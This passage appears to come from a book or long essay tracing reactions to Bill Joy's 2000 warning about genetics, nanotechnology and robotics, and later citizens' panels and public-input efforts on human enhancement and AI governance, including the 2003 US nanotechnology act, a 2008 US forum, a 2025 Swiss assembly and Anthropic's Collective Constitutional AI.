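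This history supports Joy's point about momentum, but it less clearly shows that people cannot live with a dangerous technology. A post to the Extropians list, *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* (2000), objected that nuclear weapons had not ended the world, as many had predicted they would. That is true, but fifty years without a nuclear war could be due to good luck as well as low risk.

### A tiny elite and an unwise species

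The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Kaczynski, whose name appeared only when readers turned the page. Kaczynski imagined machines that could do everything better than people. If people let the machines make the decisions, they would come to depend on them so completely that switching them off would amount to suicide. If people kept control, it would be "in the hands of a tiny elite" who no longer needed anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, a humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out, and a soft-hearted one might look after people so thoroughly that they lived like domestic animals. Joy saw some merit in this reasoning, though he called Kaczynski's crimes murderous and one of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of his.

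Kaczynski's argument is about bargaining power. Rulers have always needed other people to grow food, build things and fight, which gives those people some influence. Machines that did all the work would remove that influence. The elite would not necessarily get its way, because laws and elections might keep the machines' output in public hands. Moravec, whom Joy also quoted, predicted that in a completely free market robots would bid up the price of energy and space until human beings could not afford to live, but he added that governments could tax the robots' industries and support people in high style, perhaps for a long while.

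Joy did not reconcile the fear that a small elite would hold all the power with his own fear that any angry person could cause mass destruction alone. Protecting against one danger can make the other worse. To make sure that nobody is designing a plague, inspectors would need access to laboratories and computers everywhere, and whoever directed the inspectors would gain power over everyone else.

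Both fears rested on a low opinion of human judgement. Joy wrote that his grandmother, a nurse for almost seventy years, would probably have thought it arrogant to design a "replacement species" when people have "so much trouble managing" themselves. He believed the new powers would be much less troubling if humanity had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years. He turned for guidance to the Dalai Lama's call for compassion and universal responsibility. Philosophers have since debated whether people are morally fit for such powers. Joy's doubt about human judgement was awkward for his proposal, because agreeing to give up a technology would also take a good deal of wisdom.

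### Relinquishment

The only realistic alternative Joy saw was relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Some people wanted to settle space instead, but Joy objected that most of humanity would have to stay behind and that the settlers might take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere itself.

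Joy's main precedent was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer not creating them. International treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police because their commercial and military uses overlap. He called for inspections on an unprecedented scale, in laboratories and online, and for new ways of protecting trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

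The renunciation of biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. A country can give up germ weapons and rely on its other weapons, but giving up genetic engineering also means losing medicines and crops. The 1972 treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme after signing it.

Joy also left the proposal vague. He did not list the research that should stop, and he wrote sometimes about the three fields as a whole and sometimes about "certain" technologies within them. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. Several critics attacked a broader ban than he had clearly proposed.

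Joy wanted a much larger discussion "with people from many different backgrounds", in settings where people were not inclined to fear or favour technology for its own sake. So far he had taken the issues to select institutions, raising them twice at Aspen Institute events and proposing that the American Academy take them up alongside its work with Pugwash.

### The letters in Wired

*Wired* printed replies from 85 readers over about ten pages of its July 2000 issue, according to an Extropian who described them in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000). The Extropian had expected readers to attack the essay and was disappointed that most replies were favourable. Their writers at least applauded Joy and the magazine for raising the subject in public, and many shared his forebodings. This is one person's impression, but wishful thinking cannot explain it, because the Extropian had hoped for unfavourable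 replies.

Wired printed the occupations of the readers who wrote in, and several of the best known had made their careers in or around technology. The novelist Bruce Sterling was pleased to see an "ubergeek" bring a moral crisis to the public, and joked that one should always have the moral crisis first. Tim O'Reilly, who ran a computer-book publisher, wished that Joy's words would move political leaders. Kurzweil replied as an inventor, and wrote that he and Joy disagreed only about how narrowly to define what people should give up.

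Vinge raised a problem with enforcing bans. "Categories of relinquishment that require nonrelinquished enforcement are probably bad," he wrote. If the police needed nanomachines to find illegal ones, for example, a ban meant to keep a dangerous power from everyone would make the police the only people allowed to have it.

Other letters discussed who decides. Cantlon and Morton wrote about an elite, Baker about profit, and Miller and Becker about humanity's moral immaturity. Atlee called for citizens' panels, in which a small group of lay people studies a question, hears experts and makes recommendations. Wills wanted the discussion to include people "from all walks of life". Both proposals went further than Joy's, since a citizens' panel has a method for recruiting people who would not attend an Aspen seminar.

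The letters cannot show what the public thought, or even what *Wired*'s readers thought. People who bought the magazine were already interested in technology, only some of them chose to write in, and the editors decided which letters to print. Editors who like famous names or a lively mix of opinions will print a different balance of views from the one they received.

A smaller group was also discussing the essay on the magazine's private email list in the week it went on sale. According to Max More, the list's members included Joy, the writer Howard Rheingold, the forecaster Paul Saffo and Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Another participant, Cisler (2000), said in *Bill Joy on the threats of technology* that he had recommended adding a few "techno-skeptics". Max More offered to pass on questions from the Extropians, who otherwise had no access to the list. In June *Wired*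 advertised an email address where readers could sign up for news about the essay and the technologies. Finney sent a message to subscribe, hoping this would help the Extropians make their views heard, but had not yet received an answer when he wrote about it.

### Silicon Valley, the Extropians and the cypherpunks

People in Joy's own industry were less receptive than the letter-writers. Markoff (2000), reporting on the day the magazine went on sale, quoted Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who was then on leave. Myhrvold said people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, and thought they did so because change frightened them. Three weeks later, Joy told Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, that he had seen no broad outpouring of concern within the industry and that "ordinary people seem more able to get the point."

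Joy gave no figures for ordinary people, and Chaudhry quoted only a few specialists. Moravec told her that people would inevitably turn into robots and that this was desirable. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, called relinquishment foolish because other countries might develop the technology. John Koza, a professor who worked on genetic programming, said that scientists had discussed all these issues in the early 1990s. The theologian Jennifer Cobb, who had worked in the industry for twenty years, thought that people in a hurry to sell shares in their companies did not look far ahead. That may well explain why so few of them worried, but Merkle's point about other countries would hold even if he had no money at stake.

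On the Extropians list, the discussion ran under the subject line "Luddites are everywhere!" In the long post of March 14, the writer complained that Joy had ignored the harms his own proposal could cause, including the dangers of universal monitoring and the suffering of poor people if economic growth stopped. The writer compared Joy's fears with those about the "Y2K" computer bug, which had caused little trouble on January 1. Having been fooled by the Y2K scare, the writer had learned that the odds of a disaster matter as well as the stakes. It is reasonable to ask for the odds, but the writer did not give any either.

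The same subscriber used comparative advantage to dispute Moravec's prediction that robots would price people out of existence. Under this economic principle, even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specialising in what they are least bad at and trading for the rest. But the principle does not guarantee that they will earn enough to live on, which was Moravec's point about energy and space.

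Some critics accused Joy of belonging to an elite. The March 14 post noted that he was probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and suggested that he give his fortune away and live as a subsistence farmer in Zaire before calling for an end to growth. The journalist Virginia Postrel, in *Joy to the world*, called him "elitist as a Harvard professor" and the perfect authority to book on television. Joy's wealth has no bearing on whether the dangers are real, but it is relevant to who would be hurt most by an end to growth, because a rich American could do without further growth far more easily than a poor farmer could.

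The Extropians had argued about these technologies for years, and some were condescending about the newcomers. Brian Atkins, who helped found the Singularity Institute that summer, guessed that *Wired* and its readers had caught up with where the Extropians' mailing list had been in about 1995. Others were less hostile. Smith, who skimmed the list's archives without subscribing, had expected shallow cheerfulness from the magazine but found Joy's essay very thoughtful (*The Future Doesn't Need Us*, 2000).

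The cypherpunks, who promoted encryption as a defence against government surveillance, had a different reason to worry about the essay. On March 15 Peter Trei, who worked for RSA Security, wrote to their mailing list and a cryptographers' list. In *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, Trei (2000) urged readers of both lists to take Joy seriously, because he was not a nut and had "reputation capital to burn". He also called the essay "manna from heaven" for anyone who wanted to tighten control over people, and predicted that opponents of privacy and anonymity would cite it. Joy had conceded that enforcing the limits he proposed would mean some loss of privacy. Declan McCullagh, a journalist at *Wired*'s news service, forwarded Trei's message to his own list, Politech, the same day.

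People with very different views agreed that Joy's reputation made the essay news. Cisler recommended it to Nettime, a mailing list for critics of internet culture, because of Joy's credentials, not because he was the first to say such things. Yet Joy's expertise was in software and computer chips. He described himself as a generalist in this debate and, like most of his readers, relied on other people's work for the central claims about biology and nanotechnology.

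### Kurzweil's narrower ban

Kurzweil replied in full that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted that the dangers were real, and said that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology is the inevitable result of a trend towards smaller parts in all of technology, and that many separate projects pursue it for different reasons, so there is no single programme to stop. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and others with no scruples would be the only experts.

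Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, had drafted a guideline asking nanotechnologists not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Merkle had designed a "broadcast architecture", in which a nanomachine does not carry the instructions for copying itself and has to receive them from a secure central computer, so the copying stops if the computer stops sending them. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

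The guideline and the broadcast architecture, which requires permission from a central computer, deal well with the danger of an accident in a responsible laboratory but poorly with Joy's lone destroyer, who would comply with neither. Kurzweil's warning about driving research underground also applies to a narrow ban, though less strongly, because honest researchers would still know how to build defences. He acknowledged that the broadcast architecture cannot work in ordinary biology, where every cell carries its own instructions, so surveillance and defensive medicine would have to deal with the engineered plague, the most plausible of Joy's cases.

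Kurzweil took some comfort from how people had dealt with computer viruses. People had once feared that they would destroy computer networks, but defences had improved, and he put the damage at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers. He expected society to respond much more intensely to a threat that could kill. But people learned to stop computer viruses by suffering thousands of attacks and repairing the damage afterwards, and an average of harms and benefits is of little use for a disaster that could happen only once.

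### More's case against relinquishment

Max More replied in May with the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He complained that Joy had hardly read the people who had studied these questions for years. But More was careless with Joy's essay too, writing that a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec had set off Joy's fears. Kurzweil was actually talking with Searle, in a bar.

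More argued that relinquishment could not work. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them so much, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only the responsible countries held back, they would disarm themselves and leave the most dangerous tools to people full of hatred and ambition. More therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster while working on defences.

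The second reason was that relinquishment would be wrong, because billions of people suffered from diseases that the new technologies might cure. More described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that kills everyone one at a time and that people excuse only because they are used to it. He added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for someone who valued the search for knowledge and progress beyond human limits.

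A formula can express the disagreement about the odds. Let *p* be the probability of extinction if research continues, and *q* the probability if people try to relinquish it. Let *L* be the loss from extinction and *C* the value of the benefits given up. Relinquishment is worthwhile if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. Joy argued that *p* was large and *L* enormous, but the result also depends on *q*. More thought that a partial ban would make *q* larger than *p*, in which case relinquishment would be a mistake however terrible extinction is. The largest gap in Joy's argument is that he offered no estimate of *q*.

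More had no estimate either, and his alternative has a similar weakness. If every open society speeds up because it fears its rivals, the rivals have a reason to speed up too. Vinge had described such a race in 1998 as a possible route to extinction. More's claim about values is also harder to defend than his claim about feasibility. A person may choose to risk his own life for progress, but relinquishment concerns a risk to everyone, including people less willing to take it.

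Joy and Max More were closer in their views of human nature than they sounded. Both thought people had irrational and destructive tendencies, but More hoped to use neuroscience and other new technologies to "debug human nature", while Joy looked to ethics and restraint.

### Brown and Duguid on what Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, objected that Joy had left out society. They argued this briefly in April in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) and at length a year later in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001). Joy had written that people were rushing into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid answered that governments, courts, protest movements, professional bodies and markets were the brakes, and that forecasters miss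 them when they look only at the technology.

In their reply to Joy, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid used nuclear power as their main example. In 1940 a physicist at the California Institute of Technology predicted that households would soon run on uranium and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power a car. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Technical problems, cost, protesters, regulators and frightened neighbours had all slowed the industry. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable in the late 1990s but met similar resistance within a year or two.

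Brown and Duguid also questioned whether self-replication would run out of control. Anything that copies itself needs a suitable environment, and Merkle had pointed out that artificial replicators worked only in carefully controlled ones. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and human hosts can organise against it with measures such as sanitation and tracking infections. The economist Thomas Malthus had also made the mistake of expecting unchecked growth. He reasoned that over two centuries the population would grow 256-fold and food production only ninefold, but the population grew about sixfold and food kept pace. Belief in his forecast had helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor, and Brown and Duguid feared that exaggerating the new dangers might make civil liberties seem expendable.

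This is the best reply to Joy's claim that nothing was slowing the technologies down, but it works less well against his fear of individuals. Boycotts and regulators can stop a company that needs customers and permits, but a person who wants to release a plague needs neither. Brown and Duguid answered that laboratories watch one another closely, which would make a release harder to carry out and easier to trace. But tracing it would help more with the next attack than with the first. They also unfairly treated Joy's remedy as mainly scientists refusing to do dangerous work, when he had proposed treaties and inspections too.

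Their confidence about robots now looks misplaced. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills or common sense of a five-year-old, and that robots could not learn in any significant way. Machines now learn, hold conversations and write software. The argument about institutions does not depend on that forecast, but if machines improve faster than institutions do, institutions have less time to restrain them.

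Brown and Duguid thanked Joy for his warning. They hoped his prophecy would be "self-unfulfilling", meaning that people who heard it would act to prevent the disaster. On this view, a society that relies on its institutions to respond to danger still needs people to point the danger out.

### After the essay

As far as anyone can trace, Joy's essay changed only the attention that nanotechnology received. No field of research shut down because of it. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, counted 183 mentions of the word in popular print media in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They thought the essay was perhaps as important a cause of the increase as the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme that the US government launched in 2000 with $270 million. Because the two came out within months of each other, the counts cannot separate their effects.

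Supporters of the programme did not welcome the publicity. Bennett and Sarewitz describe a sustained effort by scientists to discredit the idea of self-copying nanomachines, with the Nobel prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley among the most hostile to Drexler. After the initial attention, the idea largely disappeared from mainstream discussion of nanotechnology's effects. Bennett and Sarewitz speculated that the scientists persisted less because of the chemistry than because of Joy's conclusion. In their view, if such machines were possible, there would be a strong case for stopping some research, and scientists found that so unthinkable that they had to declare the machines impossible. The technical objections could still be right, whatever the critics' motives.

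Pat Mooney had already asked in 1999 who would gain socially and economically from nanotechnology, and what it might do to health and the environment. His organisation, which later became the ETC Group, had campaigned against genetically modified crops. Scholars who study science and society, by contrast, had written almost nothing about nanotechnology. Bennett and Sarewitz found that these scholars took an interest only when federal money for it appeared, from about 2001.

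The government had promised money for research on the social implications of nanotechnology before Joy's essay could have influenced it. It was following the example of the Human Genome Project, which had paid for research on ethics since the early 1990s. In 1999 the presidential committee that Joy co-chaired had also recommended research on the social and economic effects of information technology. Over the first four years of the government's nanotechnology programme, the National Science Foundation spent about $10 million on the technology's social implications, less than 0.4 percent of the $2.7 billion that the government spent on nanotechnology in total. In 2003 a congressional committee held a hearing on those implications, at which lawmakers considered whether ordinary citizens should take part in the discussion.

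## Citizens' panels on human enhancement and on AI

On April 9, 2003, three years after Bill Joy's essay appeared in *Wired*, the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives discussed the dangers he had described when it met to consider a bill to fund nanotechnology research. By December, Congress had passed a law that provided for panels of ordinary citizens to discuss nanotechnology, including its possible use to raise human intelligence and to build AI smarter than humans.

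### The hearing of April 2003

The House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) opens with the hearing's charter, which cites Joy's essay warning of human extinction. The committee noted that many experts had dismissed the warning as science fiction, but that the essay had energised a debate. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny robots threaten humanity, had since spread the fear to a wider public. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman, said he did not expect nanotechnology to turn the world into gray goo, but worried that the debate about it might turn into gray goo.

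The committee invited four witnesses. Kurzweil spoke as an inventor, and Christine Peterson as president of the Foresight Institute. Vicki Colvin, a chemist, directed a centre at Rice University that studied how nanoscale materials affect health and the environment. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The next day Winner (2003) wrote on his blog that he was the only witness to question whether nanotechnology deserved public money more than other national needs.

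Several speakers had in mind genetically modified food, which the European Union was refusing to buy from the United States. Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, said that researchers could not once again simply tell the public "Trust us." Colvin said the food industry had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt", and asked Congress to spend five percent of the nanotechnology budget on social, ethical and environmental research. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, supported such research partly because he expected it to weaken groups that portrayed nanotechnology as too dangerous to pursue. This is close to Fiorino's instrumental argument that participation is valuable because it builds trust. Officials with that aim can count a calm public as a success, whether or not its worries were justified.

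Winner argued that citizens have a right to take part because they pay for the research, and they and their grandchildren will live with the results. In his testimony, abridged in the online newsletter NetFuture (2003), he reported a persistent concern that nanotechnology would add to the concentration of wealth and power, and observed that past promises of technology as an equaliser had usually proved false. He also doubted that professional ethicists would help much, saying that people in bioethics have a great deal to say about many fascinating things but rarely say "no".

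His alternative was to choose small panels of disinterested citizens, much as courts choose juries. The panels would read documents, question researchers, hear arguments from several sides and then advise on policy. He suggested they start by asking whether military uses of nanotechnology would make people safer and whether industrial uses would create or eliminate jobs.

### A clause in the nanotechnology act

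A month later Winner told NetFuture that, "much to everybody's surprise", his proposal was in the bill that the House had just passed. The Loka Institute, a small campaigning group, had argued for such panels for years, but Winner had the committee's attention because it had invited him. He followed the bill on his blog, Technopolis (2004). Critics claimed that earlier attempts to involve citizens had not worked, and over the summer he heard that the Senate had cut the passage. The final version restored some of it. The Senate passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) on November 18 and the House two days later. President George W. Bush signed it on December 3, less than eight months after the hearing.

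In *Public Law 108–153* (2003), the US Congress required the nanotechnology programme's coordination office to provide for "public input and outreach to be integrated into the Program". The office was to hold regular public discussions, and the act suggested "citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate". Winner believed this was something of a first in American lawmaking. But the clause didn't specify how many panels to hold or require anyone to respond to them, and an office could plausibly satisfy it with educational events alone. The term "consensus conference" was also ambiguous. The campaigner Dick Sclove pointed out that the National Institutes of Health already used it for events that were nothing like the open citizens' meetings held in Denmark. In his Technopolis post, Winner warned against a "counterfeit" that consulted only experts and special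 interests.

Fisher and Mahajan (2006) argued in *Contradictory intent?* that the act has conflicting aims. Of its eleven programme activities, the seventh calls for "accelerating the deployment and application" of nanotechnology by private companies. The tenth, which contains the clause on citizens' panels, calls for considering ethical, legal and environmental concerns while the technology is still under development. Companies rushing to sell products have little reason to pause over such concerns, and Congress did not say which aim takes priority. The two aims are compatible unless a panel asks for a delay or raises an objection that would take time to address, which is when its advice would matter most.

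The tenth activity also lists "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" as a concern for the programme to consider, which is surprisingly specific for a 2003 law. Fisher and Mahajan offered a generous reading, in which Congress was guarding against an unlikely but very serious danger, and a cynical one, in which it made an empty gesture to calm people down. Committee members defeated an amendment that would have reserved five percent of the programme's funds, the share Colvin had requested, for research on social and ethical implications, which favours the cynical reading. The act authorised $3.7 billion over four years, so five percent would have been about $185 million. But John Marburger, the president's science adviser, called the social provisions "heavy machinery" and took them as a sign of extraordinary congressional interest.

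The updated text of US Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2023) still contained the passage on citizens' panels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the act's funding authorisations for agencies ended with the 2008 fiscal year, but many of its provisions have no end date.

### The National Citizens' Technology Forum, 2008

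In March 2008 a research centre at Arizona State University and its partners at North Carolina State University ran a panel of the kind Winner had described. Its subject was human enhancement through the "converging technologies", meaning nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) is a report on the event by three of its organisers. They adapted the Danish consensus conference, a citizens' panel whose members have to agree on their recommendations. Denmark is small enough for everyone to meet in one place, so the American organisers instead held meetings at six universities, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California, and linked the groups online.

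Organisers at each site advertised in newspapers and on the internet, and tried to assemble a group that resembled the local community. They screened applicants for conflicts of interest and ended up with 74 people across the sites. Before the first meeting, participants received a 61-page briefing, which an official of the Danish Board of Technology and the director of a Washington nanotechnology project had reviewed for accuracy and balance. They met in their local groups for a weekend. Over the rest of the month, all six groups took part in nine two-hour online sessions and questioned five experts in some of them. The local groups then met for a second weekend, and each wrote a report that all its members could endorse. Anyone who finished received $500.

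The payment made it easier for people without much money to attend, and the participants matched the population well by sex and fairly well by race. Hamlett and colleagues called the group "somewhat more liberal and educated" than the country, but this understates the gap. Of the 74 participants, about seven (9 percent) were Republicans and about 23 had been to graduate school, whereas a representative sample would have had 20 Republicans and seven people who had been to graduate school. People who answer an advertisement for a month of discussion about brain implants are also unusual in ways that a demographic questionnaire may not pick up. Winner's jury analogy fails here because courts summon people who would never have volunteered.

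All six groups doubted that existing regulation could cope with the new technologies, and all six wanted more public information and more panels like their own. Five wanted careful safety monitoring, and five wanted public and private investment to continue. Four asked for a formal role for ethicists. Three worried that terrorists might obtain the technologies or that armies might use them in unexpected ways.

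### Who would get the enhancements

Five of the six groups recommended fair access to enhancement. Before the forum, a reader of Vinge's 1993 paper had warned that enhancement would create a sinister elite. Unlike most medicines, an enhancement can put people who don't have it at a disadvantage. An implant that improves memory, for example, may help its owner win a job partly at the expense of an applicant who could not afford one. If the better job then pays for the next implant, a difference in wealth can become a lasting difference in ability.

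The participants' worries about cost grew during the month. The share who feared that an average family could not afford enhancements rose from 63 to 76 percent, and the share who feared this for their own family rose from 48 to 60 percent. Support for a government guarantee of access, if enhancements proved too expensive for the average American, rose from 57 to 63 percent. But the share who thought insurers should pay for most kinds of enhancement fell from 74 to 55 percent. These views are compatible if people want those who can afford enhancements to pay for them and the government to help the rest.

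Five groups also wanted public money to go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people, though the boundary between treatment and enhancement is not always clear. A bionic eye is a treatment for a blind person and an enhancement for somebody who wants to see in the dark. Three groups wanted to protect the right to refuse enhancement. Guaranteed access could make that right harder to use, because once most workers have an implant, employers may expect it.

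### What 74 people can show

The table gives the main changes, with percentages converted into people on the assumption that all 74 answered.

| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that benefits will exceed risks | 82% (61) | 66% (49) |
| Government should guarantee access if the cost is too high | 57% (42) | 63% (47) |
| Insurers should pay for most kinds of enhancement | 74% (55) | 55% (41) |
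| Worried that the average family could not afford it | 63% (47) | 76% (56) |
| Worried about the converging technologies | 65% (48) | 80% (59) |
| Hopeful about the converging technologies | 98% (73) | 98% (73) |
| Should avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development | 39% (29) | 53% (39) |

On net, about 12 fewer people were certain about the benefits, and four or five more supported guaranteed access. The evidence against chance is strongest if everyone who changed sides on a question moved in the same direction. If each move were as random as a coin toss, 12 people would all move the same way about once in 2,000 trials, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall in certainty. Five people would all move the same way once in 16 trials, which is not rare. Hamlett and colleagues gave only the totals, so some people may have moved in the other direction, which would weaken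 both results.

The rise in support for guaranteed access may be even smaller. The percentages for another question, on how far people endorsed their own group's report, are consistent with 69 answers but not with 74. If only 69 people also answered the closing question on access, 63 percent is about 43 people, one more than at the start. The forum therefore provides good evidence that most of its members supported a guarantee, but almost no evidence that a month of discussion increased that majority.

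Wording also made a large difference. Before the discussions, 82 percent were at least somewhat certain that benefits would exceed risks. On another question, only 23 percent thought so and 55 percent had no opinion, perhaps because that question made it easier to say so. By the end, almost everyone had a view. The share who thought benefits would be greater had doubled to 46 percent, and the share who thought risks would be greater had risen from 6 to 28 percent. But among people with an opinion, the share who expected greater benefits had barely changed, from about 51 to 47 percent. The participants did become more worried, but the fall from 82 to 66 percent on the first question overstates how much they turned against enhancement.

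None of these figures is an estimate of American opinion. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 74 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. There was also no comparison group of people who answered both questionnaires without attending, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the forum. A panel of this size is more useful for learning why people hold their views than how many people hold them. When groups in New Hampshire and Arizona both recommend fair access, policymakers learn that people in different places still had this concern after a month of study.

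### Why the forum had no link to policy

The act had given a federal coordination office the job of convening public discussions, but a university centre organised the forum, with a grant from the National Science Foundation. Hamlett and colleagues explained that American forums of this type had usually been research and demonstration projects, outside official policymaking. In Denmark, by contrast, a board attached to parliament organises the conferences and helps bring the recommendations to members of parliament. No American agency had put a question to the 74 participants or was expecting an answer from them.

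The participants left more confident in their ability to discuss such subjects, but less convinced that their opinions or actions could affect political outcomes.

### A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss organisers of an assembly on AI in November 2025 used a method closer to jury selection. The EPFL AI Center, at the federal technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 or over. Each person received a letter inviting them to fill in a short questionnaire and say whether they would attend for four days. Of the 734 who replied, 177 were willing and available. The organisers then chose 40 by lottery, weighted so that the group would resemble the region in age,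 sex, education and politics.

Random invitations reach people who would never see or answer an advertisement, but most of those people still decline. The 177 volunteers were 2.5 percent of everyone invited. They were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The weighted lottery corrected the imbalance in education and part of the political imbalance. On the political question, 11.2 percent of respondents placed themselves on the right, compared with 6.8 percent of volunteers and 8.1 percent (three people) of the final group. A lottery can correct only for traits the organisers measure, and they did not measure interest in public meetings. The 40 members were unusually regular voters.

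The members met over two weekends. Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor, gave the introductory lecture and spoke again on the second day. The members also heard from two national politicians and from Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology policy organisation. They sorted their concerns into eight clusters, reduced those to five issues, and wrote proposals in small groups. The whole assembly then settled the wording line by line on a large screen.

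The panel's 20 proposals included a new federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI companies and users, and a label for work made by humans. Its members wanted to tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. To avoid an "all-AI" world, they also asked for more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres, a proposal few AI specialists would have thought of.

Uncontrollable AI, the danger that had occupied Vinge and Joy, almost disappeared between the survey and the proposals. Among the 734 respondents, 63 percent were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than were concerned about job losses. Job losses became one of the five issues, but none of the 20 proposals deals directly with uncontrollable AI. The members wrote in their preamble that AI is a "good servant, bad master", and called for limits on its power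 to make decisions by itself. They may have judged other problems more urgent, or not known what a Swiss policy on uncontrollable AI would look like, since nobody they heard from seems to have specialised in it.

After discussion, the Americans were more worried about enhancement, while the Swiss on average had a more favourable view of AI. The subjects, years and experts were all different, so we can infer little about either country, but the results are evidence against the idea that deliberation always makes people more cautious or always reassures them.

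The EPFL AI Center presented the proposals as a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political debate. As with the American forum, no public authority had promised to reply.

### Public input at AI companies

A company can put public opinion into effect without waiting for a legislature. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models with a method it calls constitutional AI, in which the model learns to follow a written list of principles, so a different list can produce a different model. The Collective Intelligence Project described this in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* as a direct way for the public to steer a model's behaviour. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a research paper on the experiment, Huang,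 Siddarth and colleagues (2024) started from what they saw as a growing consensus that developers should not be the only people who decide how their models behave.

The organisers sought a sample roughly representative of American adults by age, sex, income and region. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. This takes far less time than the four days in Lausanne, so many more people can take part. But participants did not hear from experts or spend a weekend debating, so the result is closer to a survey whose respondents can write some of the questions than to a citizens' assembly.

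Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reported that the public agreed with the company's own constitution in some areas and had different preferences in others. Anthropic trained a separate model on the public's version. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies on AI, wrote in an August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, that this model's answers were less biased than the standard model's in some areas. She took this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The evidence comes from one experimental model, and the company remained free to decide what to do with it.

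In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its old list of principles with a longer document. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour. Landemore complained that a small internal team had written it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but not from the tens of millions of people who use the model. She asked Anthropic to open the next revision to those users.

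Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a consultation of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, many of whom wanted AI to give them more time for life outside work. An AI interviewer questioned nearly all of them within a week, in 70 languages. No citizens' panel could match that reach. But because the consultation included only people who had chosen to use Claude, it left out people who avoid AI or cannot get it. It also asked users about their hopes without giving them a vote on the rules.

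In 2022 Meta held small online discussions on bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and over the next two years it ran two smaller forums on generative AI. In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from almost 1,000 applicants and funded them to design ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the OpenAI programme, wrote that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

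### Whoever asks the question

Critics of citizens' panels object that the organisers control the result, because they choose the question, the reading and the experts. The American forum gives this objection some support. All five of its experts worked at universities, two of them at the one that organised the event. The briefing included fictional scenes of future products. In one, people with a brain chip gradually lose the ability to sleep unless they wear a magnetic cage on their heads at night. In another, the authorities track individuals by the DNA in sewage. By the end of the month, participants opposed every enhancement in the questionnaire except implants that catch disease early, even though they had supported bionic eyes at the start. Scientists had checked that the scenes were technically plausible, but a briefing about restored sight and painless old age might have left a different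 impression.

In Switzerland, one of the members' proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, and they named EPFL itself as a possible recipient. The members may have reached this view freely. In the survey, universities were by far the most trusted developers of AI, trusted by 57 percent of respondents, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. Still, critics could easily object that EPFL hosted the assembly, supplied its main lecturer and was then named in its funding request.

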